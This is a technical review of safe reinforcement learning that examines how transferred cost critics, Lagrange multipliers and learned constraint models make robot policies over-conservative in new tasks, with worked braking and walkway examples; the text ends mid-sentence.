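# Over-conservatism when cost critics, Lagrange multipliers and constraint models are transferred to new tasks

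## Constrained reinforcement learning and what carries over to a new task

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the control software of a robot, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward behaviour that earns more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, which counts collisions, falls or other harm. The agent then tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost below a limit. It must fail many times to learn what causes harm, so developers often let it fail in a simulator or a laboratory and reuse part of what it learned, the safety component, in another setting. The first setting is called the source task and the second is called the target task.

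A reused component may miss dangers that are new in the target task, or it may forbid actions that are harmless there. The second error is called over-conservatism. An over-conservative agent stays safe, but it collects less reward than it could and may stop exploring. The problem is easy to overlook because a suitably careful agent and an over-careful one can have identical safety records.

### The constrained problem and the cost critic

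The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. At each time step the agent observes a state s, picks an action a, and receives a reward r and a cost c. The task's dynamics P give the probability of each possible next state. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and two expected totals describe how well it does:

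R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]  and  C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ]

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, gives later steps less weight. The problem is to maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit. Since C(π) is an average, a single run of the task (an episode) may exceed the limit, and a limit above zero permits some costly steps. Going further below the limit is not rewarded. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) repeats a point made by Ray, Achiam and Amodei in 2019 that once a system meets its safety threshold, further improvement does not make it safer.

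To act on the constraint, the agent needs a forecast of cost. A cost critic is a learned function Q_c(s, a) that predicts the cumulative cost of taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the prediction for one step to the prediction for the next:

Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[Q_c(s′, a′)], where s′ comes from P and a′ from π

Training uses this equation to compute a target for the critic. In the algorithm that *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) starts from, the target is the observed cost of a recorded step plus the discounted prediction for the next state, and training moves the critic's output toward it. If the step cost 1, the next prediction is 10 and γ is 0.99, the target is 10.9. The algorithm also trains a reward critic of the same form. The textbook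 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using the two critics together to update the policy, raising the reward advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average) and lowering the corresponding cost advantage.

The Bellman equation for Q_c includes both the dynamics and the policy. If a robot slides differently on the floor, or steers differently after the current step, the correct value of Q_c changes even where the immediate cost is the same. The reward is not in the equation, so it affects Q_c only by changing the policy.

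A safety critic is a cost critic whose cost is failure itself. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one with an indicator I(s) that equals 1 in a failure state, such as a fallen robot, and 0 elsewhere:

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

Failure ends the episode, so the correct value lies between 0 and 1 and is the discounted probability that the policy will fail. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, aim at a critic that does not depend on the task policy. Their harm function h(s) is positive in unsafe states, and the ideal critic gives the worst harm still to come if the agent behaves as safely as possible from the next step on:

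Q_h(s, a) = max{h(s), min over a′ of Q_h(s′, a′)}

Taking the minimum over actions, instead of averaging over the policy's choices, makes the correct value independent of the reward, though it still depends on the dynamics.

### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Standard training algorithms maximise one quantity and have no place for a side condition. Lagrangian methods get around this by attaching a non-negative weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, to cost:

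max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The inner minimum over λ enforces the constraint. If a policy's cost exceeds the limit, C(π) − d is positive, and increasing λ drives the expression toward minus infinity. If the cost is below the limit, the minimum is at λ = 0 and only R(π) is left. The outer maximum therefore selects the policy with the highest reward among those that respect the limit.

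In practice, algorithms work in the opposite order. They hold λ fixed, improve the policy on reward minus λ times cost, and then revise λ. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that both orders give the same optimal value, provided that rewards stay within fixed bounds and at least one policy meets the constraint with room to spare. The revision step is

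λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d))

with a learning rate α. Cost above the limit raises the multiplier and cost below the limit lowers it. The outer maximum keeps λ from going negative, which would turn cost into a reward. The speed of the correction depends on α and on the size of the gap. With α = 0.01, a limit of 25 and a policy that uses 5, a multiplier of 5 loses 0.2 per update and needs 25 updates to reach zero.

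Spoor and colleagues note that too low a multiplier permits constraint violations, while too high a multiplier produces cautious policies with poor returns. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of the open-source safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, lists a large initial λ or a large learning rate as a possible cause of low reward. A multiplier carried over from another task becomes the initial λ for the new one.

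### Penalties and masks

A cost estimate can restrain an agent as a penalty in the policy's objective or as a mask on the policy's actions. With a penalty, training moves the policy toward actions with a high value of Q(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a), where Q is the reward critic. A mask works when the agent acts. It sets the policy's probability to zero for any action whose predicted cost exceeds a threshold ε, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

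The same critic error affects a penalty and a mask differently. Suppose that driving forward has a reward value of 10 and a true future cost of 2, which the critic overestimates at 8, while waiting has a reward value of 4 and no cost. With λ = 0.5, driving forward scores 6 after the penalty and waiting scores 4, so the agent still drives. With λ = 1, the scores are 2 and 4, so it waits. Under a penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh the overestimate, but a mask with a threshold of 5 removes driving forward whatever the reward.

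Srinivasan and colleagues used one safety critic in two ways during training on the target task. It masked actions whose predicted risk of failure exceeded a threshold, and it entered the policy's objective with its own multiplier. If every sampled action exceeded the threshold, the agent took the one with the lowest predicted risk. In their experiments, this action typically steadied the robot and limited the reward it could collect for the rest of the episode. Changing the threshold alone can also change the agent's route. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent took the long way round at a threshold of 0.05 and went straight across at 0.2.

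Robots with continuous controls often use a safety filter, which replaces a rejected action with the nearest acceptable one. Zhang and colleagues point out that even when the safety estimate is right, the nearest acceptable action may not have the best long-run reward. They address this by training the task policy with the filter in place, so that the policy can adapt to the corrections.

### What carries over, and what changes around it

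Developers can carry over safety components such as a cost critic, a Lagrange multiplier, or a constraint model, which is a learned function that labels states or actions as allowed or forbidden. They can also carry over the policy. In a warm start, they begin training in the target task with the old policy and critics unchanged.

Keeping the cost critic separate from the reward critic makes reuse easier because λ can change without disturbing either critic's predictions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the alternative, a single network trained on reward minus λ times cost. When λ changes a lot, that whole network has to adapt, which is slow.

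Studies differ in what they change in the target task. Srinivasan and colleagues changed the goal by raising a four-legged robot's target speed from 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second, and in a variant they also raised the friction of its feet. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) covers tasks with different objectives. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), Zubia, Simão and Jansen varied the mass and friction of a simulated robot between 0.5 and 1.5 times their source values. The table follows from the definitions above and assumes that both tasks count the same events as costs.

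| Component | New dynamics | New reward | New policy | New cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost critic | Wrong, because actions lead to different states | Wrong only if the policy changes in response | Wrong, because later actions differ | Still valid, though a mask threshold based on the old limit may not be |
| Lagrange multiplier | Usually wrong | Usually wrong | Out of step until policy and multiplier adjust together | Usually wrong |
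| Constraint model | Depends on what it labels | Still valid | Still valid, unless its labels reflect one policy's failures | Still valid, but stricter than a limit that permits some cost |

When a constraint model is applied under new dynamics, it is important to distinguish states that are already failures from states that lead to failure. A car touching a wall is in the failure set on any road surface. If the car can no longer stop before hitting the wall, it is in the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which no sequence of actions prevents failure, and better brakes make this set smaller.

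Guarantees of safe transfer usually assume that most of these changes do not occur. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) proved that a policy that is safe in the source task stays safe in the target if both tasks have the same actions and safety-relevant dynamics, and the source's cost limit is no higher than the target's. The condition on the limits is reasonable for safety, but it allows excess caution. A policy trained to a limit of 5 remains safe under a limit of 25, but it may leave four fifths of the permitted cost unused.

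### When caution becomes over-conservatism

Let π_best be the policy with the highest reward among all those that satisfy the target task's own constraint. For a policy π that also satisfies it, the reward lost is

R(π_best) − R(π)

with both terms measured in the target task. Over-conservatism is the part of this loss that comes from avoiding permitted actions. Poor training can also lose reward, so it helps to look at the cost as well: an over-conservative policy usually leaves part of the limit unused.

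Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every policy that maximises reward without regard to cost breaks the limit, then every best policy within the limit uses all of it. In such problems, a policy that stays below the limit is losing reward. The proof mixes two policies. Suppose the limit is 25, a cautious policy has cost 10 and reward 100, and an unconstrained optimum has cost 60 and reward 200. An agent that follows the unconstrained policy in a random 30% of episodes and the cautious one in the rest has an expected cost of 25 and an expected reward of 130, so the cautious policy was not the best available. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions and allows any stationary policy, so a neural network that cannot represent the mixture may not achieve its reward.

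Where the condition fails, low cost alone doesn't show whether a policy is over-conservative. For example, a delivery robot might have a cost limit of 25. In one building, the shortest corridor is dry, and the robot takes it for a reward of 100 at a cost of 0. No policy does better, even though the robot uses none of its limit. In another building, the shortest corridor has a wet patch. Crossing it still earns 100 but incurs a cost of 20, while the dry detour earns 70 at a cost of 0. A robot that takes the detour also has a cost of 0, but it earns 30 less than it could within the limit.

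Results from Spoor and colleagues show how much the return lost by staying under a cost limit can vary. They trained agents from scratch on standard simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, comparing fixed multipliers with automatically updated ones. In a task where a simple robot drives in circles, a fixed multiplier gave a cost of 4.75 and a return of 45.16, while an updated one gave 23.37 and 46.10. The fixed multiplier left about four fifths of the limit unused, but its return was only about 2% lower, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs. For a two-legged walker under a speed constraint, a fixed multiplier gave a cost of 2.96 and a return of 2,669, while an updated one gave 22.64 and 3,128. Here the return with the fixed multiplier was about 15% lower. Higher cost did not always come with higher return. On the circle task, another update rule gave a cost of 19.94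 but a return of only 41.80, which is hard to attribute to caution.

Nobody knows π_best in tasks of this size, so an experiment has to use a substitute that also stays within the limit. Srinivasan and colleagues called their agent's policy on a cube-rotation task overly cautious because it earned less reward than an unconstrained agent, but the unconstrained agent also dropped the cube more often. Part of the difference may be reward that any policy would have to give up to stay within the limit, and the comparison doesn't show how much.

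### Four measures of transfer

Yang and colleagues informally introduced four measures of safe transfer, adapted from ordinary reinforcement learning, and Zubia and colleagues defined them more formally. All four compare an agent that uses source knowledge with one that learns the target task from scratch.

- **Safety jump-start** is the relative difference in cost in the first training epoch: the transferred agent's cost minus the scratch agent's, divided by the scratch agent's. Negative values are better. (In Yang and colleagues' version a larger jump-start is better, so the signs do not match across papers.)
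- **Return jump-start** is the corresponding difference in reward at the start of training. Higher is better.
- **Difference in time to safety** is the time the scratch agent takes to get below the cost limit and stay there, minus the time the transferred agent takes. Positive values mean that transfer saved time.
- **Difference in time to optimum** makes the same comparison for the time needed to reach the best performance.

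Neither safety measure can detect over-conservatism. The formal definition of safety jump-start treats any cost below the limit as equal to the limit. If the limit is 25 and an agent trained from scratch starts at a cost of 500, transferred agents with costs of 25 and 0 both score −95%. Time to safety doesn't distinguish them either, since both are safe from the first epoch.

The reward measures work better, although early values can mislead. Chen and colleagues gave an agent a warm start on a ball-rolling task with a cost limit of 20. It began with a reasonably good policy but then did worse than an agent trained from scratch, which return jump-start alone would not show. If a transferred agent never reaches the optimum, the difference in time to optimum has no finite value, so the comparison has to use the reward gap at the end of training.

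Zubia and colleagues include this concern in their problem statement. They minimise the worst-case safety jump-start, subject to the difference in time to optimum staying above a set threshold. In many environments, a policy of doing nothing is safe under any dynamics but doesn't help an agent learn the task.

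## Constraint models that encode the source task's dynamics

A constraint model transferred to a robot with better brakes stays correct if it labels the failure set, but becomes too strict if it labels the backward reachable tube. Developers cannot always tell which set a learned model labels, because nobody wrote the labels by hand.

### Inferring constraints from safe demonstrations

Some constraints are hard to specify in code, such as keeping an off-road vehicle away from terrain that would flip it over. Inverse constraint learning instead uses demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints that expert agents follow, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) define the task in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The usual method assumes that the reward is known and looks for behaviour that would have earned more reward but that the expert avoided. If the shortest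 route to a goal runs through a tree and every demonstration goes round it, the tree is probably forbidden.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) introduced a widely used version that alternates between two steps. The algorithm first trains a policy for each task to maximise reward under the current constraint estimate. It then trains a classifier to distinguish states these policies visit from states the experts visit, and the classifier becomes the next estimate. The tasks have different goals but share one constraint, so together their demonstrations cover more of the state space than demonstrations from a single task would.

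An inferred constraint is attractive partly because developers might reuse it elsewhere. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that constraints often belong to the environment, as a speed limit applies to all vehicles, and reuses constraints inferred from one simulated robot to train two others. The argument works if the inferred constraint is the failure set. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, the inferred constraint is instead the backward reachable tube, which depends on how the demonstrator's robot moves.

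### Why demonstrations reveal the tube

Let F be the failure set and BRT(F) its backward reachable tube. The first result in the paper, Lemma 4.1, compares two experts with the same performance objective. One must never enter F, and the other must never enter BRT(F). The lemma states that the two problems have the same best policies, and the proof has two parts:

- From any state in the tube, failure is unavoidable. A policy that never enters F therefore never enters BRT(F) either.
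- Every failure state is itself in the tube. A policy that never enters BRT(F) therefore never enters F.

Both problems allow the same policies, so they also have the same best policies. Safe demonstrations alone therefore cannot distinguish the two sets. For example, a driver who never hits a tree also never drives at full speed two metres in front of one, and a recording doesn't show which of these the driver was trying to avoid.

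If there are disturbances such as wind, the tube in the first part of the proof contains every state from which the worst possible disturbance forces a failure. An expert who meets only mild wind could pass through such a state and recover, so the lemma applies to experts who avoid failure under the worst disturbance.

The lemma leaves open which set an algorithm will return. Theorem 4.2 answers this for one round of an idealised algorithm. Both the expert and the learner maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, which pays the policy for acting randomly. The argument runs as follows:

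1. The initial constraint allows everything. The learner solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the entropy bonus gives it some chance of visiting every state.
2. The expert obeys the true constraint. By the lemma, it never visits the tube. Its own entropy bonus gives it some chance of visiting every state outside the tube.
3. The algorithm trains a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's. If ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) are the rates at which the learner and the expert visit state s, the best possible classifier is

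c(s) = log(ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s))

4. Inside the tube, ρ_E is zero and ρ_L is positive, so c(s) is infinite. Outside the tube both rates are positive, so c(s) is finite. The states with an infinite value are exactly the tube.

If the learner visits a state twice as often as the expert, for example, c(s) is log 2, or about 0.69. The value goes to infinity only if the expert never visits that state.

The theorem assumes that training finds the optimal policies and classifier, and that the expert visits every state in the safe region. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is difficult to guarantee in practice. With several tasks, the coverage requirement is weaker because each safe state needs a visit from only one of the experts.

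This assumption matters for over-conservatism because the classifier compares only visits. If the learner reaches a safe state that no expert visited, that state also gets an infinite value. An inferred constraint can therefore forbid safe states that are missing from the demonstrations, even when the dynamics are unchanged.

### The simulated-car test

To test how closely a real algorithm matches the theorem, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car whose state is its position and heading. The car had to drive between various start and goal positions without touching a circular obstacle of radius 1. Its base forward speed was 0.6, and its two controls changed the speed and set the turning rate. Both controls ranged from −1.5 to 1.5 in an agile version and from −0.7 to 0.7 in a non-agile version. A disturbance could push the car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

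The agile car has a much better chance of escape because it can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest diagonal push of about 0.85. The non-agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so if it is close to the obstacle and facing it, the disturbance can push the car into the obstacle before it can turn away.

For each version, the researchers trained experts that knew everything about the obstacle and collected about 200 demonstrations. They ran the multi-task algorithm for five rounds. The classifier's output ranged from −1 to 1, and they treated values above 0.6 as forbidden. For comparison, they computed the true tubes numerically on a grid with 200 points for each of the three state variables.

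The computed tube was larger for the non-agile car, and the inferred constraints resembled the tubes in both cases but did not match them exactly. The researchers attributed the mismatch to limited expert coverage. Adding tasks would have helped, but each one requires training a full reinforcement learning policy. The study reports accuracy, precision and recall averaged over three training runs. According to their caption, these scores use the true failure set as the reference, so the evidence for a match with the tube comes mainly from the plotted shapes.

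The result may explain why researchers had mistaken inferred constraints for failure sets. Much of the earlier work used agile simulated robots, for which the two sets are nearly the same. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) includes an extreme case, a point robot that can stop instantly, so its tube is exactly the obstacle.

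### A braking example

A robot that drives straight at a wall shows how much a transferred tube can forbid. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses this case to separate states that satisfy a constraint now from states that can go on satisfying it. A robot with speed v and maximum deceleration b needs a distance of

v² / (2b)

to stop. If it is closer to the wall than that, it is in the tube.

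Suppose the source robot decelerates at 2 m/s² and the target robot at 6 m/s². To stop from 6 m/s, the source robot needs 36/4 = 9 m and the target robot needs 36/12 = 3 m. A constraint inferred from the source robot forbids travelling at 6 m/s anywhere within 9 m of the wall. The target robot could safely travel at that speed until it is 3 m away, so the constraint is too strict over 6 m of its approach.

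The forbidden margin grows with the square of the speed, from 1.5 m at 3 m/s to 24 m at 12 m/s. A test at low speed could therefore miss most of the problem.

The constraint also adds a second to each stop. To obey it, the target robot has to brake as gently as the source robot, so it takes 3 seconds to cover the last 9 m. By braking harder, it could drive the first 6 m at full speed in 1 second and stop over the remaining 3 m in another second. The extra second doesn't make the robot any safer under the target task's own constraint.

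In some tasks no policy can satisfy the transferred constraint. Suppose every episode starts with the target robot coming round a corner at 6 m/s, 5 m from a wall. The robot can stop with 2 m to spare, but the transferred constraint forbids its starting state, so every policy breaks the constraint at the first step. A Lagrangian method with a cost limit of zero would keep raising the multiplier because no policy could meet the limit. Qadri and colleagues call such problems infeasible and leave them out of their transfer analysis.

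A different problem arises when the constraint forbids the goal. If the robot starts far from the wall but has to pass a checkpoint 4 m from it at 6 m/s, some policies obey the constraint, but none of them completes the task. The agent can avoid every violation by staying away from the checkpoint, much like the policy of doing nothing.

Derajić describes a representation that separates the parts of this calculation. The safety value is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a non-negative correction for the robot's dynamics, and a neural network learns only the correction. In the braking example, the correction at 6 m/s is 9 m for the source robot and 3 m for the target robot. The distance to the wall is the same for both, so only the correction would need replacing.

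### Three directions of transfer

Qadri and colleagues analyzed mathematically what happens when a constraint is transferred between robots that differ in agility. They did not train target policies with the transferred constraints. They assumed that the tubes are nested, with the tube of a more agile robot lying entirely inside that of a less agile one. If a robot is agile enough to avoid every failure, its tube is just the failure set.

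A target robot must stay out of the source tube and any state from which it would inevitably enter that tube. Together these states form the combined forbidden set. The transferred constraint is too strict if this set is larger than the target robot's own tube. The table applies this test to robots approaching a wall at 6 m/s.

| Source robot | Target robot | Distance forbidden by the source tube | Distance the target robot must keep | Excess |
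|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops instantly | Brakes at 2 m/s² | 0 m | 9 m | 0 m |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | Brakes at 6 m/s² | 9 m | 9 m | 6 m |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² | Brakes at 2 m/s² | 3 m | 9 m | 0 m |

When the source robot can stop instantly, the transferred constraint is the failure set. By Lemma 4.1, avoiding the failure set and avoiding the target robot's own tube give the same best policies, so there is no excess caution. Transferring a constraint from a less agile robot to a more agile one does create excess caution, as in the braking example. The paper's reasoning is sound in both cases.

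The last row contradicts Qadri and colleagues' claim that moving a constraint from a moderately agile robot to a less agile one also makes the target robot avoid states in which it could have remained safe. They argue that the combined forbidden set is a superset of the target robot's own tube, but with nested tubes the two sets are equal.

From any state outside the target robot's tube, by definition, some policy avoids failure forever, and every later state on its path is also outside the tube. Derajić calls the set of all such states the maximal safe set. *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026) calls it the maximal controlled invariant subset, meaning the largest region within the allowed states where a controller can keep the system indefinitely. Because the source tube lies inside the target tube, a robot that stays in its maximal safe set never enters the source tube. The combined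 forbidden set therefore contains none of these states and is no larger than the target tube. It is also no smaller, because the source tube includes every failure state.

This holds in the braking example. A target robot that starts to brake at 2 m/s² when it is 9 m from the wall stops just as it reaches the wall. As it slows, its distance from the wall is always three times what the source robot would need to stop from the same speed. It therefore never enters the source tube, and the transferred constraint does not make it brake earlier.

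The argument assumes that the target policy plans far enough ahead to stay out of the source tube permanently. An action mask that checks only whether the next state is forbidden does not plan ahead, so it would allow too much when the source robot brakes better than the target robot. At 6 m/s and 4 m from the wall, for example, the source constraint still allows the target robot to continue, although the target robot needs 9 m to stop.

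### Errors and tubes that are not nested

Excess caution could still appear when a constraint moves to a less agile robot, but it would have a different cause, most likely approximation error. Suppose the classifier wrongly forbids a patch of open floor on a straight track because no demonstration crossed it. At 6 m/s, a robot that brakes at 6 m/s² has to start slowing down 3 m before the patch, while one that brakes at 2 m/s² has to start 9 m before it. The same error therefore forces the less agile robot to slow down over a longer stretch of track.

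Yang and Sibai found that such errors occur without any transfer. They used inferred constraints to label states as safe or unsafe, trained a safety filter on these labels, and compared it with a filter trained on the true labels. For the point robot that can stop instantly, the expert trajectories were concentrated around the obstacle, and the inferred constraint also marked the open region further away as forbidden. The robot never collided under either filter, but it reached its goal in 80.6% of runs with the inferred labels and 86.2% with the true ones.

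Errors can also make a constraint too loose. In the same study, a simulated quadrotor reached its goal in 77.2% of runs and collided in 17.1% with the inferred labels, compared with 98.0% and 1.5% with the true labels. A lower success rate alone therefore does not show over-conservatism, since some of the unsuccessful runs were crashes.

A second possible cause is that the tubes are not nested. Robots can differ in more than one ability, so neither may be more agile in every situation. For example, a source robot with strong brakes and slow steering and a target robot with weak brakes and quick steering might both be heading for a narrow post at 6 m/s. From 2.5 m away, the source robot can neither stop nor swerve in time. The target robot cannot stop either, but it can steer round the post. The source tube includes this state and the target tube does not, so the transferred constraint forbids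 a safe manoeuvre even though the target robot has worse brakes.

Disturbances can have the same effect. If the demonstrator had to allow for strong wind, its tube includes states that are dangerous only in strong wind. A less agile robot working indoors might be safe in some of them.

A finite prediction horizon can also make a constraint look too conservative. The nesting argument uses tubes with no time limit, but Derajić also defines finite-horizon tubes, such as all states from which the robot must fail within one second. A robot that has to stay out of this tube for the next second must also avoid some states where failure is up to two seconds away, which looks like extra caution compared with the one-second tube. But if the tubes with no time limit are nested, those additional states lead to failure anyway, and avoiding them has a downside only if the episode would have ended before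 the failure.

To reduce the dependence on dynamics, Qadri and colleagues propose intersecting constraints learned from several different systems, which would leave a set closer to the failure set.

### Inferred rewards have a similar weakness

Qadri and colleagues liken learning a tube rather than a failure set to learning a value function rather than a reward function. A value function makes it easier to find a good policy for the current system but is harder to transfer. This might suggest inferring a single reward from the demonstrations that already includes the penalty for unsafe behaviour.

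*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) showed that such a reward can also depend on the source task. Many rewards explain the same demonstrations, and some differ by terms that leave the best policy unchanged under the source dynamics but alter it under other dynamics. The paper proved that, for a broad class of entropy-like bonuses, inferred rewards are guaranteed to work under all nearby dynamics and all cost limits only if they equal the expert's true reward up to a constant.

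Their smallest example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. A constraint limits the second action to 75% of choices, and an expert with an entropy bonus takes it exactly that often. An algorithm that ignores the constraint infers a reward difference of about 1.1 from this behaviour, instead of 2. If a target task removes the limit, an agent trained on the inferred reward will still take the second action 75% of the time, because that reward includes the effect of the old constraint. With the true reward, the agent would take it 88% of the time.

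### Safety critics that rely on a nominal model

A safety component can also encode source dynamics in a model that it uses while the agent runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) studies this with a simulated four-legged robot. A safety critic predicts whether the robot will complete a set number of further time steps without a failure that ends the episode. A safety filter uses this prediction to make small corrections to the policy's actions.

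To judge an action, the filter needs an estimate of how safe the robot will be after taking it. The researchers compared two ways of producing this estimate. In the state-only version, a nominal model (the simulator's standard description of the robot and its surroundings) predicts the next state, and the critic evaluates that prediction. In the state-action version, the critic predicts the resulting safety directly from the current state and the action. It learns to do this from recorded transitions, so the filter needs no separate model.

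The critics were trained on flat ground with randomised physical properties. In the hardest test, the robot walked on uneven ground and received stronger pushes. In one recorded run, the state-only version raised a false alarm between about steps 175 and 190. Using the nominal model, the filter predicted that the safety value would drop sharply to about 0.5, but the critic's value for the state the robot actually reached stayed close to 1. The filter therefore made corrections that the robot did not need. Ju and colleagues note that when the model's error has the opposite sign, the filter can miss an imminent failure.

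The comparison in this run isolates the nominal model's error, because the same critic evaluated both the predicted and the actual next state. It doesn't show whether the critic was right about either state. Judged by success rates and returns over five training runs, the state-action version did better under pushes and changed terrain, and slightly better when random noise occasionally disturbed the robot's actions. When the noise became frequent, the state-only version did better, which the researchers attribute to the state-action critic's direct dependence on the action.

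The state-action critic also encodes source dynamics, because its predictions reflect the transitions in its training data, averaged over the randomised conditions. It avoids the additional error of a fixed model, but its predictions could still be wrong for a target robot far outside those conditions.

The critic's prediction horizon also affects how conservative it is. Under strong pushes, the robot had the best balance of success and return with a horizon of 25 steps, or half a second. A 50-step horizon tended to give worse results because the longer predictions were harder to learn and became too pessimistic in unfamiliar conditions. The filter therefore intervened more often, which lowered returns and in some cases restricted the robot so much that the success rate also fell.

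Researchers disagree about how much of a safety component different robots can share. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) shares learned prediction across robots but gives each one its own safety module, on the grounds that properties such as stopping distance and traversable slope must not carry over. *CrossSafe* (2026) instead trains one safety critic for many two-armed robots, with a description of each robot's links and joints as input. In simulation, this reduced collisions even on robots the critic was not trained on, but collision rates remained relatively high and the method offers no formal guarantee. The input also has to describe whatever differs between the robots, and links and joints alone would not distinguish two robots that differ only in how hard they can brake.

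## Cost critics tied to the source policy and data

A cost critic can be wrong in a target task even when the dynamics and failure set are the same as in the source task. Its prediction for an action depends on how the agent behaves afterwards, and the agent may have followed a different policy in the source task. The prediction is also unreliable for actions that were rare in the source data.

### One action, two correct predictions

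Suppose a robot steps onto a narrow walkway and then needs five more steps to cross it. The first step is harmless. A careless policy has a 10% chance of falling at each of the five further steps, so its total chance of falling is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

A careful policy has a 1% chance at each step, so its risk over five steps is 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%. Without discounting, 41% and 5% are both correct safety-critic values for the same action in the same state. A mask with a 20% threshold blocks the action under the careless policy and allows it under the careful one. If developers train the critic under the careless policy and reuse it with the careful one, the robot never steps onto the walkway, although it could cross at a 5% risk. The opposite transfer is dangerous, because the mask would let a careless policy take a 41% risk.

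Discounting lowers both values without necessarily closing the gap between them. With Srinivasan and colleagues' default settings, a discount factor of 0.7 and a threshold of 10%, the values are about 12% and 1%, so the mask still blocks one and allows the other. These settings also make the critic short-sighted. A failure that is certain to happen seven steps later has a value of 0.7⁷, or about 8%, which is low enough to pass the mask.

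The ideal critic of Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem because it assumes the safest possible later behaviour. Its value can never exceed the worst harm that a given policy will cause, so an accurate critic for a particular policy is always at least as cautious as the ideal one. The researchers approximate the ideal critic by training a separate backup actor to choose the least harmful action and using that choice in the Bellman target. The resulting critic approves actions that are safe only if the agent can follow them with equally safe ones, so the safety filter must be ready to intervene later.

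### The two phases of SQRL

Srinivasan and colleagues introduced the approach of training a safety critic on one task and then using it to constrain learning on another. Their algorithm is called safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL).

The first phase uses a source task where failures are tolerable. The algorithm alternates between training an exploratory policy on reward and running that policy with a mask to collect episodes for the critic. It keeps these episodes in a small separate buffer so the critic learns mostly from recent behaviour. During collection, the agent favours actions whose predicted risk is just below the threshold, because their outcomes are the most informative about where the boundary lies.

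In the second phase, the agent starts the target task with the pretrained policy and critic. At each step it samples several actions and applies the mask with threshold ε. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected value of

r(s, a) + ν(ε − Q_safe(s, a))

plus an entropy bonus, where ν is a Lagrange multiplier. The penalty trains the policy to propose acceptable actions in the first place, which leaves fewer for the mask to reject.

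When no action passes the safety threshold, SQRL takes the least risky one. This is sensible in an emergency, but a pessimistic critic can trigger this fallback all the time. If the threshold is 10% and the critic predicts a risk between 12% and 30% for every action, the agent takes the 12% action at each step and the task reward has no influence on its choice.

### Why careless data make the critic pessimistic

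Off-policy algorithms store experience from all of the agent's policies, including the nearly random one at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a critic trained on all of this data may become too pessimistic. Early in training, a safe action may be followed by several unsafe ones that lead to failure, and the critic then learns to associate the safe action with that failure. Collecting the critic's data with the masked policy counters this, because safe actions are then followed by behaviour more like that of the constrained agent in the target task.

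The implementation only partly achieves this. According to the paper's appendix, the Bellman target uses next actions from the unmasked policy, because an untrained critic predicts failure almost everywhere and would reject most safe actions. Suppose that in the next state the policy chooses an action with a 2% risk four times out of five and one with a 40% risk the rest of the time. A mask that rejects actions above 10% risk removes the second action, so the masked agent's risk is 2%. The target instead uses the unmasked average of 9.6%, even though the agent never acts without the mask. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to avoid the risky action.

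Training under a more careful policy can produce a worse critic. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) uses a safety critic to decide when a recovery policy should take over from the task policy. In a simulated navigation task, a critic trained under a random policy led to more reward and less cost than one trained under a recovery policy. Only the critic trained under the random policy made predictions that fell evenly with distance from an obstacle. This is likely because a policy that avoids danger generates little data about dangerous actions.

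That comparison covers a single environment, but it is consistent with how masks work. A critic that overestimates every risk can still rank actions correctly, and a higher threshold can compensate for the overestimate. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared an SQRL-style critic with the known safe states of a simple system and found that the critic largely identified them, although its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. SQRL tunes the threshold and discount factor in the source task because experimenting in the target task would be unsafe. Settings that suit the source policy's risk values may therefore be too strict for a more careful target policy.

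### What the guarantee assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent uses during fine-tuning keeps its discounted failure probability within the threshold. The proof relies on four assumptions, which they do not impose in their experiments:

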